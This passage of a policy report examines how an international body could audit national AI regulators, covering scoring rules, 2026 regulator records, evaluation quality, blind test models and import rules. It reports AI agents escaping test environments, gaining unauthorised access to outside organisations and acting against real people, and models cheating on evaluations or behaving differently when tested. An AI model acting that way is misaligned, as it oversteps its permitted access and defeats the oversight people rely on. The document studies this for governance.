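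An audit modelled on FATF's would also test results. For AI, these might be that developers find and fix dangerous abilities before release, and that the regulator learns of serious incidents quickly and makes a repeat less likely. Auditors could judge both by tracing cases. In Lorvia, they would start with the release that went ahead despite a failed safeguard and ask who read the report, when, and what they did next. These records are much harder to fake than a policy written the week before an audit, because a year of emails, test logs and company records would all have to agree. The auditors would have to choose the cases themselves, partly from press reports and developers' files, because the office would otherwise show them only its successes.

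### How an average hides a failure

Suppose auditors ask five questions on each of the eight elements, 40 in all (these numbers are invented). Lorvia has now hired evaluators and begun testing models. The regulator in neighbouring Tarsia is fairly good at everything.

| Element | Lorvia: satisfactory answers | Tarsia: satisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Independence | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
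| Budget | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Qualified staff | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Technical guidance | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Licensing or approval | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Surveillance after release | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Sanctions | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| **Total** | **32 of 40 (80%)** | **32 of 40 (80%)** |

Both countries score 80% overall, but Lorvia has satisfactory answers to only 3 of the 10 questions on enforcement (surveillance and sanctions). The average doesn't show this because enforcement accounts for only a quarter of the questions. With a pass mark of 75%, a country could fail all 10 enforcement questions, get the other 30 right and still be certified.

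A minimum score for each element would prevent this. If every country needed at least 60% on every element, Tarsia would pass and Lorvia would fail because it scored 40% on surveillance and 20% on sanctions. Lorvia's government would also learn what to fix. Under the average alone, it could gain points most easily by correcting its one wrong answer on staff, which would raise its total to 82.5% without changing enforcement.

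If each element has a minimum score but only five questions, one disputed judgement could take a country from 60% to 40% and close its export markets. The auditors would need more questions on enforcement, and a second team to check borderline results. A country could also reach 60% on sanctions with trained lawyers, an appeals procedure and a published scale of fines, without ever having penalised anyone. Countries should therefore have to pass a few questions whatever their score. ICAO comes close to this by scoring priority questions separately and telling states that do badly on them to act urgently, but it sets no pass mark.

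### Existing grades for countries

Existing comparisons of countries don't answer most of these questions. Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, for example, has mainly ranked governments on how ready they are to use AI in public services. The closest thing to an audit is the World Internet Conference's survey of 24 countries. Its method is more careful than most, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) explains it in a long appendix.

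Researchers looked for 130 facts about each country, such as whether a regulator has statutory powers over AI, and recorded each as a yes or a no. They combined these into 22 indicators and put every country in one of five tiers on each, from S at the top down to D. To reach a given tier, a country needed a particular combination of facts rather than a total number of points, so many minor policies could not make up for a missing essential. The researchers did not count the adoption of a rule as evidence that anyone applied it.

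Only about five of the 24 countries reached the top two tiers for controlling how AI is deployed. Both tiers require an authority to have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so this result comes close to the audit question about stopping a release.

Other tiers are easier to reach than they sound. A country gets an A for its laws if it has one binding AI rule for a single sector and an authority has called in one company for a "regulatory meeting" about a product. The survey also counts work by a country's companies and universities, so a country could get an A for testing because its developers and academics published enough test results, even if its regulator had never tested a model.

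A "no" in the survey means only that the researchers found no public evidence, which may reflect what a government puts on its website more than what its regulator does. France, Germany and Italy also get credit for EU rules that an office in Brussels partly enforces. Still, an auditor could use the survey to decide what to ask a country. It may be hard to find auditors with no ties to those they audit. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped lead the survey, also chairs the scientific panel set up under the EU's AI Act.

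### What an auditor would find at the end of 2026

**European Union.** Of the five jurisdictions considered here, the EU has the strongest legal powers over frontier models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise other AI systems on their territory, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). An auditor would therefore have to visit Brussels as well as the national capitals.

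Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Refusing to answer a request for information can itself bring a fine, The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports.

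The office has started to use these powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that more than 30 companies received requests.

The office's first hard case concerns two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reports that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. But lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts testing beyond the office's reach,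 and Euronews also asks whether the act covers models that escape during tests (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). If the lawyers are right, an auditor would have to record that the office lacks legal power over testing, the stage at which both incidents happened.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper". That is partly true. Compulsory requests are real enforcement, but by late November the Commission was still asking both companies for more details and had announced no fine or recall. Its detailed procedure for fines was still a draft in October (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). After four months, it is too early to call this a failure.

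Staffing looks weaker. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that Pour Demain also signed in November. The letter points out that the act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing and test results. An auditor should ask how many such claims the office has checked.

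The United States has no general federal AI law and no single regulator to audit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce, works on testing and standards but cannot order a company to delay releasing a model. Some states have gone further. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

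Congress has no shortage of proposals. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counts dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, and the main drafts would fill different gaps:

- The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June, would require audits of leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
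- A Senate draft from September would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- A bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reports.

The House draft would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft would override state laws as well. These provisions matter to an auditor as much as the new powers do, because if Congress removed California's reporting duty before a federal agency could replace it, the country would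 have less oversight for a while, despite having a stronger law on paper.

None of these had become law by early December. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president opposed to regulation. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published another framework in October, for catastrophic AI risks. Democrats have since won both chambers, which makes a stronger law more likely, but President Trump can still veto it.

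The Cyberspace Administration of China leads on AI rules, often jointly with other ministries. Companies must file their algorithms and pass security assessments if their systems could influence public opinion or social order, according to *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026). Qiao and colleagues also list rules on generative AI, labelling, human-like chatbots and AI agents.

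China probably has the longest enforcement record of the five. In June 2025, the administration announced that a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. An auditor would want to know how many of those cases involved dangerous abilities, since much of the administration's work is controlling content. The administration would also do badly on independence, because it doubles as the office of a Communist Party commission.

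**United Kingdom.** Britain's AI Security Institute has published research on more than 30 frontier systems, Qiao and colleagues note, so it would do well on staff and technical guidance. But the government set it up without legal powers, and developers give it access voluntarily. Enforcement falls to older regulators. In January 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, began investigating X under online safety law over sexualised images made with its Grok chatbot. The European Commission opened its own investigation of X over Grok that month. Neither law is specific to AI. Britain has the opposite problem to Lorvia, which had a law but nobody able to run a test when it first met the auditors.

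South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate breaches and order companies to stop them, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. An auditor should therefore expect to find almost no penalties yet. The privacy regulator has had more effect. In February 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on that regulator's recommendation. An auditor who visited only the ministry would miss this.

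### Can audits start without agreed standards?

ICAO's auditors can ask hundreds of precise questions because member states agreed on detailed standards decades before the audits began. A state may depart from a standard but must notify ICAO when it does, and just over 60% of audited states have an effective system for giving this notice. AI regulators have no comparable standards.

Wasi and colleagues call this a "standardization vacuum". One country may class a system as low risk while another classes it as high risk, with no common technical language for comparing their reasons. They point out that Europe's data protection law worked partly because companies could use an existing security standard, ISO 27001, to put it into practice. They doubt this would work as well for AI. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages information, while an AI standard also has to cover how a model behaves,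 which can change with a new prompt or setting.

The EU has run into the same shortage. According to Lawfare, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, depending partly on when technical standards were ready. The EU does have a code of practice for frontier models, which most of the relevant developers have signed. It is a useful draft for an international standard, but governments outside the EU have not agreed to enforce it.

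Wasi and colleagues propose that each AI system carry a machine-readable label listing its bias, energy use and data sources. These labels would make products easier to compare across borders. They would help much less with frontier models, because a regulator could not use them to determine whether a model can plan a cyberattack.

Auditors could start before the standards exist, because most of the questions in the first table do not depend on them. An auditor does not need an agreed way to test models to find out whether a regulator has money, whether a minister overruled it and whether it followed up a known fault. The auditor can also judge a regulator against its own national law, but a country with lax rules could then pass by enforcing them perfectly. The founding states would therefore have to agree on minimum powers and duties. The list could fit on a page, though agreeing on it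 would take hard bargaining. It would include the power to see test results and stop a release, and a duty to record every exemption.

Starting from outcomes alone would be riskier. Serious AI incidents are still few, governments and companies may hide them, and two teams could reasonably disagree about whether a regulator prevented one. FATF published its first Recommendations in 1990 and added outcome ratings only in 2013, so its assessors could draw on more than two decades of shared rules. An AI certifying body that started with outcomes would be rating them before it had such rules. Its early ratings should carry no trade penalties, but it could use the findings to write its standards. For example, if auditors in several countries found regulators accepting test reports that left out failed attempts, the next standard could require developers to include them.

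Audits of licensing and technical guidance would have to wait longest, because they require agreement on what makes a good test. Until that agreement exists, auditors could confirm that Lorvia's office ordered a test and acted on the result, but they could not fairly refuse the office a certificate for using a test that was too easy.

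## Can outsiders judge the quality of a country's model evaluations?

An auditor can easily confirm that a regulator ordered a test, but will find it much harder to tell whether the test could have found a dangerous ability. A national pre-deployment evaluation has six parts: a threat model, a choice of tests, an effort to draw out the model's abilities, access to the model, a test of its safeguards, and a decision. A regulator can do any of these badly and still produce a report that covers all six.

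### How a weak evaluation can look complete

Suppose Lorvia's office wants to know whether a new model could help criminals break into company networks. The office starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause the harm and how the AI would help them. If it considers only beginners, it may overlook how much the model would speed up a skilled gang. Evaluators disagree about how much of this work they need to do. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says members of an international network of government AI institutes have discussed whether evaluations should use threat models at all. Some evaluations measure only performance on public benchmarks, not risk.

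The office then chooses tests to fit the threat. A very hard test can mislead, because a model that fails it may still be able to do easier things that cause harm. A test can also contain errors. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a joint exercise by the network in 2025, the instructions for one hacking task gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Someone who saw only the final score would have blamed the model for those failures.

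A model's score depends partly on "elicitation", the effort evaluators make to draw out its abilities. They may rewrite the instructions, supply better tools or let the model work for longer. If they make too little effort, a dangerous model gets a low score and looks safe. In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model a reading test that included unanswerable questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives scores of 73.3 for the British team, 77.5 for the Singaporean team and 82.7 for the American team, which had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions. Scores also depend on the model's settings. In the 2025 exercise, one model's average score on a set of hacking tasks fell by about 39% when evaluators raised its "temperature", which controls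 the randomness of its answers, from 0.55 to 1.15.

An evaluator's access to models can vary by developer. When UK AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research, it could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) discloses this difference, but a less careful report might present both results side by side without mentioning it.

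A safeguard test checks whether users can get around a model's protections. Lorvia's testers might send 100 plainly harmful requests and record 100 refusals without ever trying a disguised request or another language. A model can also do well on a test because it is incompetent. Canada's institute found that two models resisted some attacks better in Farsi than in English, probably because they were worse at following the attacker's instructions in Farsi. The institute expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

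Finally, the office has to decide how to act on the results. France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators to settle beforehand which decision their work will inform and which results would change it, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If Lorvia's office sets no threshold in advance, it can call any score acceptable after seeing it.

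Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so an auditor should ask how realistic the tests were and give good behaviour in an obvious test less weight than bad behaviour.

### Reading, watching or repeating the tests

An auditor could check a country's model evaluations by reading the regulator's file, observing its tests, repeating them, or sending it models whose properties the auditor already knows.

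| Method | Access the auditor needs | Expertise the auditor needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | Test plans, settings, full transcripts and logs | Enough to recognise a weak or broken test | Anything the regulator left out |
| Observing the tests | A seat beside the evaluators, perhaps for days | Enough to follow the work as it happens | How the evaluators work when nobody is watching |
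| Repeating the tests | The model, the regulator's code and secure computers | A full evaluation team | Mistakes that both teams make |
| Sending blind reference models | None to the country's own models | A team that can build models with known abilities | Favours to real developers |

Reading the file takes the fewest resources, but a summary is not enough. In the 2025 exercise, evaluators searched two models' transcripts from one set of hacking tasks for signs of technical faults, such as missing files. They found signs in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A more capable model could probably have worked around these faults, but they may still have made both models look weaker than they were. Transcripts can also reveal cheating, which UK AISI reported in frontier model evaluations in July 2026. A model that cheats may score higher than its skill warrants.

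The file is most useful if the auditor also knows what method the evaluators were supposed to follow. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the document or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A government might show auditors its unpublished methods in confidence, but the public could not then check the auditors' conclusions.

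An auditor who observes the tests can see what the evaluators do when something goes wrong. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, and the version they received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Both teams adapted the software around the model to deal with this, according to the American standards agency NIST. A less careful team might have left the software unchanged and recorded a low score.

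But evaluators will be more careful when an auditor is watching, and auditors can't watch everything. In the hacking part of the 2025 exercise, the teams ran each of 119 tasks ten times, which made nearly 1,200 attempts per model before they changed any settings.

### Do two teams get the same result?

If an auditor repeats a test and gets a different answer, the regulator may have tested badly, or the two teams may simply have made different reasonable choices. The best evidence on this comes from the international network, which began in 2024 and has ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya. It has published three joint exercises, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, note. (Trager, who led the work on the IAIO, is one of the co-authors.)

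In the 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean teams also tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, on primary-school mathematics. The Americans got 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. The teams then shared their code and logs and found that they had used different limits on answer length and different ways of extracting the final answer from the text. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

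The teams were skilled, met every week and used an easy public test. An auditor working alone on a harder test should expect larger differences. To find the cause of a difference, the auditor would need the regulator's code and logs as well as the model, so even after repeating the tests, they would still have to read the file.

The second exercise, in early 2025, tested safeguards in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in five categories, including privacy, violent crime and attempts to get around safeguards, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). But Singapore ran all the tests on its own platform, so the exercise could not show whether another team would have got the same scores.

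The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. UK AISI led the hacking tests and ran them with Australia's institute and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also describes the AI Office's part.

The hacking tests showed how much chance affects a result. On the easier of two sets of tasks, one model solved 49% of the tasks in some attempts but not others, and the other model did so for 57%. An auditor who tried each task once could therefore disagree with a careful regulator by chance alone. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so an auditor might not need many more than that.

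Results also depend on whether humans or AI models score the tests. In the fraud and leaks tests, two AI models and human annotators judged whether each agent had behaved safely. The AI judges disagreed with the humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. A regulator that relied on an AI judge could therefore report a much better safety record than an auditor who read the same transcripts.

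Taking part in a joint exercise does not prove that an institute can test a model alone. Adan and colleagues found that the lead institutes ran the models in every exercise, but found no record of Kenya or Canada ever running one. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the 2025 exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles or lacked the means to do more. A certifying body would therefore learn more by asking which staff ran which tests than by counting the institutes named on a joint report.

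Two institutes have also sometimes tested the same commercial model. The American and British institutes tested o1 on hacking, biology, and software and AI development, in what NIST describes as "separate but complementary" tests. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Joint work like this can catch mistakes, but it doesn't show how often two teams working alone would disagree about whether a model was safe to release. A certifying body would need to know that rate before treating a disagreement as a failed audit.

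Repeating tests of dangerous abilities is also risky. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during a hacking evaluation. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk tests, then tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring evaluations in real time. By October it could resume most evaluations. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it, so strict controls may make a test safer but less realistic. UK AISI is one of the best-funded institutes and still had this problem, so a certifying body should not repeat such tests without its own secure facilities.

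### Sending models with known properties

Laboratories that test blood or drinking water take proficiency tests. An organiser sends them samples whose contents it knows and checks their results. In a blind test, the laboratory cannot tell these samples from its ordinary ones.

A certifying body could do something similar with AI. It might train an openly available model to be good at one kind of attack on a practice network, but in such a way that the ability shows only when evaluators try hard to draw it out. It would submit such models to Lorvia's office for evaluation, mixed with harmless ones so that the office couldn't get a perfect score by calling every model dangerous.

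In the network's published exercises, the teams compared their methods and results with one another, but nobody had planted a dangerous ability for them to find.

A small number of samples proves very little. Suppose a regulator misses 20% of dangerous models. It has a 0.8 chance of catching any one of them, so if each sample is a separate chance, its probability of catching five in a row is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

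With five samples, a regulator that overlooks one dangerous model in five would get a perfect score about 33% of the time. The figure falls to 5.5% with 13 samples and 4.4% with 14, but regulators that overlook fewer dangerous models are harder to tell apart.

| Share of dangerous models the regulator misses | Chance of catching all 5 | Chance of catching all 14 | Chance of catching all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
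| 2% | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| 5% | 77% | 49% | 21% |
| 10% | 59% | 23% | 4% |
| 20% | 33% | 4% | 0.1% |

Requiring a perfect score would also fail some good regulators. One that misses only 2% of dangerous models would fail a 14-sample test about a quarter of the time, and its country might lose its export markets as a result. A fairer test would use 22 dangerous samples and allow one miss. The regulator that misses 20% would still pass less than 5% of the time, while the one that misses 2% would pass about 93% of the time.

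The samples also have to cover every kind of danger in the standard. If Lorvia's office never tests for biological abilities, it will miss every biological sample, even if it catches every hacking one. Spreading 14 samples over five kinds of danger leaves about three for each, and a regulator that misses 20% of one kind would still catch all three about half the time.

Keeping the samples blind may be the biggest practical problem. Lorvian firms released five frontier models in a year, so 14 dangerous samples and a similar number of harmless ones would greatly outnumber the real models. If the certifying body sent only five dangerous samples a year, sending all 14 would take almost three years, and the office might have different staff by then. A model from an unknown company would also look suspicious, so a real developer would have to submit the sample as its own.

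The certifying body could instead tell the office that it was sending samples but not which ones were dangerous. This would be much easier to arrange. It would measure what the evaluators can do when they are trying their hardest, which is still useful because an office with no competent evaluators would fail either way.

The reference models would probably be weaker than the best commercial ones, because the certifying body could not afford to train a frontier model. A regulator might do well on them and still be unable to test the newest model from a leading company. Under the IAIO proposal, developers or third parties would evaluate the models, so some regulators might never run a test themselves. The certifying body could send those regulators evaluation reports with planted mistakes, such as a broken task or a missing safeguard test, and count how many they noticed.

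### Common rules for evaluators

Auditors would find all four methods easier if evaluators recorded their work the same way. The network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published its first joint guidance in July 2026. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) is intended for third-party evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. It covers how to choose benchmarks, keep logs, find bugs, draw out a model's abilities and make results comparable.

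An auditor could turn this guidance into a checklist for the regulator's file. Reports are much easier to compare when they include the temperature, the number of attempts and the scoring rules than when they give only a percentage. But the guidance covers automated tests, and the network still plans to give particular attention to agents, which proved harder to test than chatbots in the 2025 exercise.

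Other work concerns audits of the companies that build frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out the approach of AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. It proposes AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can give. It also calls for independent auditors with deep, secure and timely access to information, and discusses the risks of letting the audited company pay the auditor.

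These audits would examine a developer's safety and security practices, so they could not replace an audit of the regulator, but they could save a certifying body a lot of work. If an independent auditor had already examined a Lorvian developer in depth, the certifying body could check whether Lorvia's office had reached the same conclusions. It could also copy the idea of levels, giving a certificate based on reading files a lower level than one based on repeated tests and blind samples. Foreign governments could then decide how much to rely on each.

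### Does the firewall hide bad testing?

A state with frontier developers has good reasons to limit an auditor's access. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run a copy of it. Training methods and the tests themselves are also valuable. Canada's AI institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators are open about their aims and methods but withhold details such as datasets on biological weapons or ways to get around safeguards. This is sensible because a published list of successful attacks would help criminals, and a developer could train its next model on published test questions.

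Even allies can have difficulty getting access to each other's models. Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (September 2026) that Anthropic had declined, for the second time in a month, to submit a model for testing. An international body with staff from rival states could expect less access than a close ally gets.

Trager and colleagues propose making the national regulator a "firewall", so that the IAIO would learn only what it needs to judge the regulator. This would reduce the risk that IAIO staff learn technical secrets through their work, or that someone steals the data the IAIO stores. Some states are already believed to have used the nuclear agency, the IAEA, to learn nuclear secrets.

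Some information would still have to cross the firewall. For example, the IAIO might need to know how efficient the best algorithms had become to set a sensible threshold for computation. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the way the IAEA handles secret intelligence. After the Gulf War of 1991 exposed hidden nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency decided to consider information from national intelligence services. It limited access to a few staff, made them sign nondisclosure agreements, punished leaks and improved its security. A government could also brief the agency's director general in private. Trager and colleagues expect similar rules to help the IAIO but admit that such rules "likely will not fully solve" the problem.

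The comparison is weaker for auditing than for setting standards. A government that gives the IAEA intelligence about another country usually wants the agency to find a violation, so it has reason to share as much as it safely can. When the IAIO audits a state's model evaluations, the secrets belong to the state under audit, which would prefer that nobody found a fault. The IAEA could also check for itself whether a tip was true, while the IAIO would have no similar way to check a claim that a secret test went well.

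So the firewall can hide bad testing, because a regulator can give the same excuse for withholding an embarrassing mistake as for withholding a trade secret. Trager and colleagues themselves quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who said that people would have less faith in a lift if a sign said the building's owner had inspected it. He was defending international inspections, but the point applies equally to a regulator that vouches for its own tests.

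But much of what an auditor needs is not a technical secret. Lorvia's office could disclose how many times it ran each test, how long it gave the model, how many failures came from technical faults, and whether it finished testing before the release date, without revealing how the developer built the model. The auditor could read the more sensitive transcripts in a locked room at the office and take no copies. States could also agree in advance on what a regulator may withhold, so that it could not invent a new reason during the audit.

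Auditors can repeat some tests without holding the weights. They could write the questions and watch Lorvia's staff put them to the model inside the office. The office might secretly substitute a safer model, but once the real one was on sale, the auditors could open an ordinary account and compare its answers. Any differences might also arise because the developer changed the model or its safeguards before release. The comparison would come too late to stop the release, but it could still show that the regulator had misled the auditors.

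Blind samples fit best with the firewall, because the secrets belong to the auditor and nobody has to reveal anything about a Lorvian model. The office would need to return only its verdict and perhaps a short explanation. But an office that catches all 14 samples may still approve a dangerous model from the country's largest company because a minister wants it released. The certifying body would therefore need blind samples to test whether the evaluators are competent, and files on real models to check whether the regulator acts on their findings.

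If a state refuses to show even those files, the certifying body should record that it could not verify the testing and withhold the certificate. Otherwise the countries with the most advanced and most secret models would face the lightest checks.

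## How could imports be made to depend on certification?

If the certifying body refuses Lorvia a certificate, the countries that trade with it have to decide what to stop at the border. Aviation authorities can turn away an aircraft, but AI can arrive as an online service, a downloaded file, a part of someone else's software, or a machine designed with a model's help. The import rule that Trager and colleagues propose would cover all of these, but each needs different proof and a different person to check it.

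### A model reached over the internet

When a foreign customer uses a Lorvian chatbot, the model stays on its developer's computers and only the questions and answers cross the border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. An importing state would have to require companies under its jurisdiction, such as app stores, cloud marketplaces, payment firms and business customers, to check each developer's country against the list of certified countries.

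The law would also have to define what counts as a Lorvian model. A firm might train a model in Lorvia, run it in a certified country and sell it through a subsidiary somewhere else. The certificate concerns the regulator that oversaw the model's development, so the place of training and testing seems the best criterion, although it is much harder for outsiders to check than a company's registered address.

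China already controls access to its market for online models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) explains that the Cyberspace Administration screens both foreign and domestic models before their public release. The administration judges the model and ignores the quality of the developer's home regulator. China also controls its internet far more tightly than most countries. In South Korea, by contrast, people could still use DeepSeek's website after the company suspended new downloads of its app in 2025.

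Individuals could get around an import rule with software that hides their location. A company would find this harder, because it signs contracts, pays invoices and has auditors. The rule could therefore cut off much of Lorvia's commercial revenue even if many private users ignored it.

### A model anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, so a government that wanted to keep the weights out had 11 days to act. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall published weights, and that users can bypass the built-in safeguards by retraining the model.

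A ban could still have some effect. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that users need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, all of which are subject to American law. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks controls can work after weights are published, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

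These companies could recognise a banned file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) recommends that firms record the hash of every model they use, along with its source, version and licence. But changing a single number in the file changes the hash, so a banned model would go unrecognised after a little extra training. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggests that downloadable weights could make an outright ban almost impossible to enforce.

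A ban would probably remove uncertified models from large cloud services and law-abiding companies, while criminals kept their copies. An import rule would not deter someone willing to rob a bank. In autumn 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

The United States might also need new legislation. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, Washington has no legal tool for controlling model weights, although officials have suggested using emergency powers over commerce. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether the US constitution protects weights as speech.

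### Software with a foreign model inside

A company can build a product on another developer's model and sell it under its own name. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, reported that American firms were widely using Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use was hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their investigation looked closely at three companies but did not accuse any of them of breaking the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year, according to the same source.

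Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. A customs authority would have had no shipment, invoice or contract to check.

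The third company, Anysphere, makes the coding tool Cursor. It built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot, but this became public only after an independent developer recognised the base model. A customer who wanted to avoid Chinese models could have bought Composer 2 without knowing it was built on one.

The chairs want sellers to provide an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. An import rule would need a similar list, which the seller would sign and large customers would demand before buying. A seller could lie, but the Cursor case shows that outsiders can sometimes recognise a hidden model, so heavy penalties for false lists might deter some sellers.

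The report's 12 recommendations also include a standard for recording where models come from, regular evaluation of Chinese models and an effort to build American open-weight ones (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairs would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The Trump administration has considered a milder step, requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

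The chairs' ban depends on the developer's nationality, so China could not get it lifted by improving its regulator. Certification would give Chinese developers a way back into the market. Just Security proposes a third approach, requiring every model, American or Chinese, to pass the same safety tests, perhaps run by a neutral international agency.

### What would removal cost?

The chairs compare Chinese models to the telecoms equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. DoorDash's evidence suggests that removing a model is usually easier. The company said it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but estimated up to six months for one embedded in a larger system.

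DoorDash has good engineers and knows which models it runs, but a hospital that bought software with an unnamed model inside might spend longer finding the model than replacing it. The difficulty of switching also depends on the alternatives. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the most recent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones, so many firms would have to pay more or accept a worse model.

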